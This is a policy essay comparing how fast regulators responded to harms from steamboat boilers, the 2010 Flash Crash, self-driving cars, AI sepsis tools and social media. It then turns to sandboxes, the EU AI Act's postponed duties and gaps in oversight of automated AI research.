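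*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The paper proves that this cap gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how far the company's interests differ from society's. The cap is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would always have reason to stick to later. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Kaplan thinks companies could game the measure used in the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November.

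### Steamboat boilers

Regulators may learn very slowly even from deaths that nobody disputes. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened near Marietta, Ohio, on 9 June 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but their laws covered only journeys within one state.

In 1830, when nobody understood why boilers exploded, the federal government offered to pay for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted engineering. Its researchers spent nearly seven years on the problem and blew up boilers in a quarry. The tests showed that a slow rise in pressure could be just as deadly as a sudden one. Many steamboat men had believed that only a sudden rise could burst a boiler.

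Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed about 150 people. The law required inspections twice a year but set no criteria for them, and each inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. A second law in 1852 required yearly boiler tests at one and a half times working pressure. It also let inspectors order changes and license engineers.

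*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares the number of boiler explosions on western rivers with estimates of how far people travelled. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, explosions per person-mile averaged more than 60% below the level the earlier trend predicted. But the rate had already fallen by about 90% between 1825 and 1852, which the paper attributes to better equipment and management. It suggests government research may have saved more lives than regulation did. But that research was slow to reach the people who needed it. The first separate printing of the Franklin Institute's report was only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it until the Patent Office printed long extracts in 1849.

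### The Flash Crash

Stock-market regulators acted much faster in 2010. On 6 May the Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points in about five minutes and quickly recovered, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved a first set of trading curbs. The SEC (2010) announced that exchanges would pause trading in a large company's stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

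City AM's *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* reported that the crash was still unexplained at that point. The SEC could act anyway because a pause in trading limits the damage from a sudden price swing whatever its cause. It introduced the rule as a pilot that the exchanges would adjust as they gained experience, and extended it to more stocks in September. The exchanges already recorded every trade, and one regulator had authority over all of them.

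The SEC also had an older model to copy, the market-wide curbs that exchanges introduced after the crash of 1987. Those curbs did not trigger in May 2010 because the market's overall fall stayed just below their threshold. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement for the pilot that blocks trades outside a moving price band, with a planned start in February 2013, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers*. On one morning in August 2015, the new system paused trading nearly 1,300 times, which made some investment funds harder to price. The exchanges then revised it again, so a safeguard whose first version took five weeks needed years of changes to work well.

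### Self-driving cars

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, although a human safety driver was at the wheel. The federal road safety agency did not order companies to report crashes involving automated driving until June 2021. The reports help investigators find patterns, but they don't include the distance each company's cars have driven, so they can't show on their own whether the cars are getting safer.

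California was quicker because companies there needed permits. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Twenty-two days later the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars and of initially failing to show officials the video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

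Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits. By September 2026 it had opened its service in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

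Self-driving cars are good evidence for extending trust in stages. California issued separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying passengers, so it could stop one company immediately without banning the technology. But its officials relied on that company for much of their evidence. Regulators would depend on AI companies even more for evidence about automated research, because no bystanders would be there to see it go wrong.

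### AI medical devices

Medical regulators had authority over devices long before AI arrived. In 1976, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) new powers to review medical devices after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women. A company that sells AI for reading X-rays therefore normally needs FDA clearance.

Hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool for years without FDA clearance, partly because the law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published evidence that the tool performed badly. They could test it independently because hospital records showed which patients later developed sepsis. In September 2022, FDA guidance listed software that predicts time-critical conditions such as sepsis among the products the agency regulates as devices. Guidance isn't binding, so some patients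 may not have been better protected until much later.

The FDA has also had to adapt its procedures to products that keep changing. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to approve a plan for future updates, so the maker of an AI device doesn't need a new review for each update the plan covers. This works only if the maker can foresee what the updates will do.

### When nobody can trace the harm

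The evidence is much weaker for social media. Suppose a new feature raises the share of teenagers with depression from 10% to 10.5%. Among a million teenage users, it would cause 5,000 extra cases, but no doctor could tell which ones. A randomised trial would need nearly 60,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even that trial might miss harm that appears only once a teenager's friends use the feature too. Gans similarly argues that some algorithms look harmless in short tests but change behaviour more widely after release.

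Australia began banning children under 16 from major social media platforms in December 2025, while researchers still disagreed about how much harm the platforms caused. Governments can act without proof, but then they struggle to know which feature to change or whether a rule has worked.

The dates for all five cases are:

| Case | First clear harm or failure | First rules with real force | Delay | Main evidence |
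|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | June 1816 | August 1852 | 36 years | Wrecks and experiments |
| Flash Crash | May 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks | Trading records |
| Self-driving cars | March 2018 | June 2021 (crash reporting) | 3 years | Company reports and video |
| AI sepsis prediction | June 2021 | September 2022 (guidance) | 15 months | Hospital records |
| Social media | Disputed | December 2025 (Australia) | Unknown | Surveys, trials and company data |

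The regulators who acted quickly already had legal authority, good records and a way to stop the activity. The amount of harm does not explain the differences. By one estimate that Langlois and colleagues cite, steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848, whereas the Flash Crash killed nobody. Five chosen cases can't establish a general rule, and the newest ones benefited from institutions created in response to earlier disasters.

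### Do lessons cross from one sector to another?

Steam boilers are a discouraging example, because regulation spread slowly between sectors that used the same dangerous machine. The 1852 law's stronger inspections covered passenger boats, while the weaker system from 1838 continued for many years on boats without passengers. Neither covered factories. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state passed a strict boiler law two years later, 55 years after Congress had shown that pressure tests and competent inspectors could work.

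Private companies spread some of the knowledge between sectors sooner. ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History* reports that an insurer founded in Hartford in 1866 began supervising the construction and installation of boilers in 1879. The insurer had a financial reason to prevent explosions wherever it had customers. AI insurers could likewise work to prevent ordinary malfunctions, but no insurer could pay for an irreversible catastrophe.

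General methods seem to transfer between sectors more easily than detailed rules. Pilots began using checklists after a bomber crashed in 1935, and the World Health Organization adapted the idea for surgery in 2008. Incident reports, staged permits and automatic pauses could be useful for AI in several sectors. But the right threshold for a pause depends on the sector, and may need to change when the sector's technology does. Buenaventura and colleagues warn, for example, that AI could create risks in finance that differ markedly from those of older automated trading.

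In the United States, federal attention to AI does not closely match experts' views of which sectors are most vulnerable. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares how much 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 covered 14 sectors with how vulnerable 272 experts judged each sector to be. Public administration, national security, information and scientific services got the most coverage. Finance and health care got less, although experts rated both as highly vulnerable.

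This doesn't prove that banks and hospitals are poorly regulated. The collection leaves out most general laws, such as those on medical negligence, and includes proposals that never became law. Hung and colleagues also used an AI model to classify the documents. Their finding that most documents that mention a sector give it no more than a few sentences may matter more. Few documents discuss the risks of AI agents interacting with one another. A regulator looking for a tested rule to copy from another sector would find little in most of the documents.

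### Sandboxes and Europe's postponed rules

Regulatory sandboxes, in the usual sense of supervised trials, could produce such tested rules. The evidence that they help companies is better than the evidence that they make products safer. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, found that financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after joining Britain's sandbox. This shows that investors valued the scheme, but not what regulators learned.

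Utah offers more direct evidence of learning. The state opened an AI policy office in 2024, chose mental health as its first subject, and had a law on mental health chatbots by March 2025. In January 2026 it announced a trial that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If all 250 are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% (3/250), so the trial can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. Sandboxes like this one are also small, and the companies that volunteer may be unusually careful.

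The European Union wrote its main AI rules before AI was in wide use. The AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

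The delay can reasonably be defended, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready, and steamboat inspections achieved very little when they lacked clear criteria. But the postponed duties include keeping records of what high-risk systems do, so regulators will also wait longer for the evidence they need to improve the rules. The first high-risk duties will begin in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The AI Futures Project's forecast allows for AI to fully automate research by that same month.

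### What sector regulators cannot reach

The AI Act's high-risk duties would probably not cover automated AI research even if they began on time. The Act exempts military systems, systems made solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. It has separate rules for powerful general-purpose models, but lawyers disagree about how far these apply to a model a company uses only internally.

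American sector regulators have a similar problem. Neither the FDA nor the road safety agency has authority over an AI company that uses a model to train its successor. The SEC can require a company that sells shares to tell investors about serious risks, but that power doesn't let it stop a dangerous experiment. A bank's regulator might also discover a flaw in a model that hospitals use too, yet have no authority over the developer and no duty to warn the hospitals.

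A regulator for AI developers could fill this gap, because it would have authority over a model whatever sector used it. California took a small step in this direction in January 2026, when it began requiring the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law does not require developers to get the officials' approval before using those models to build the next ones.
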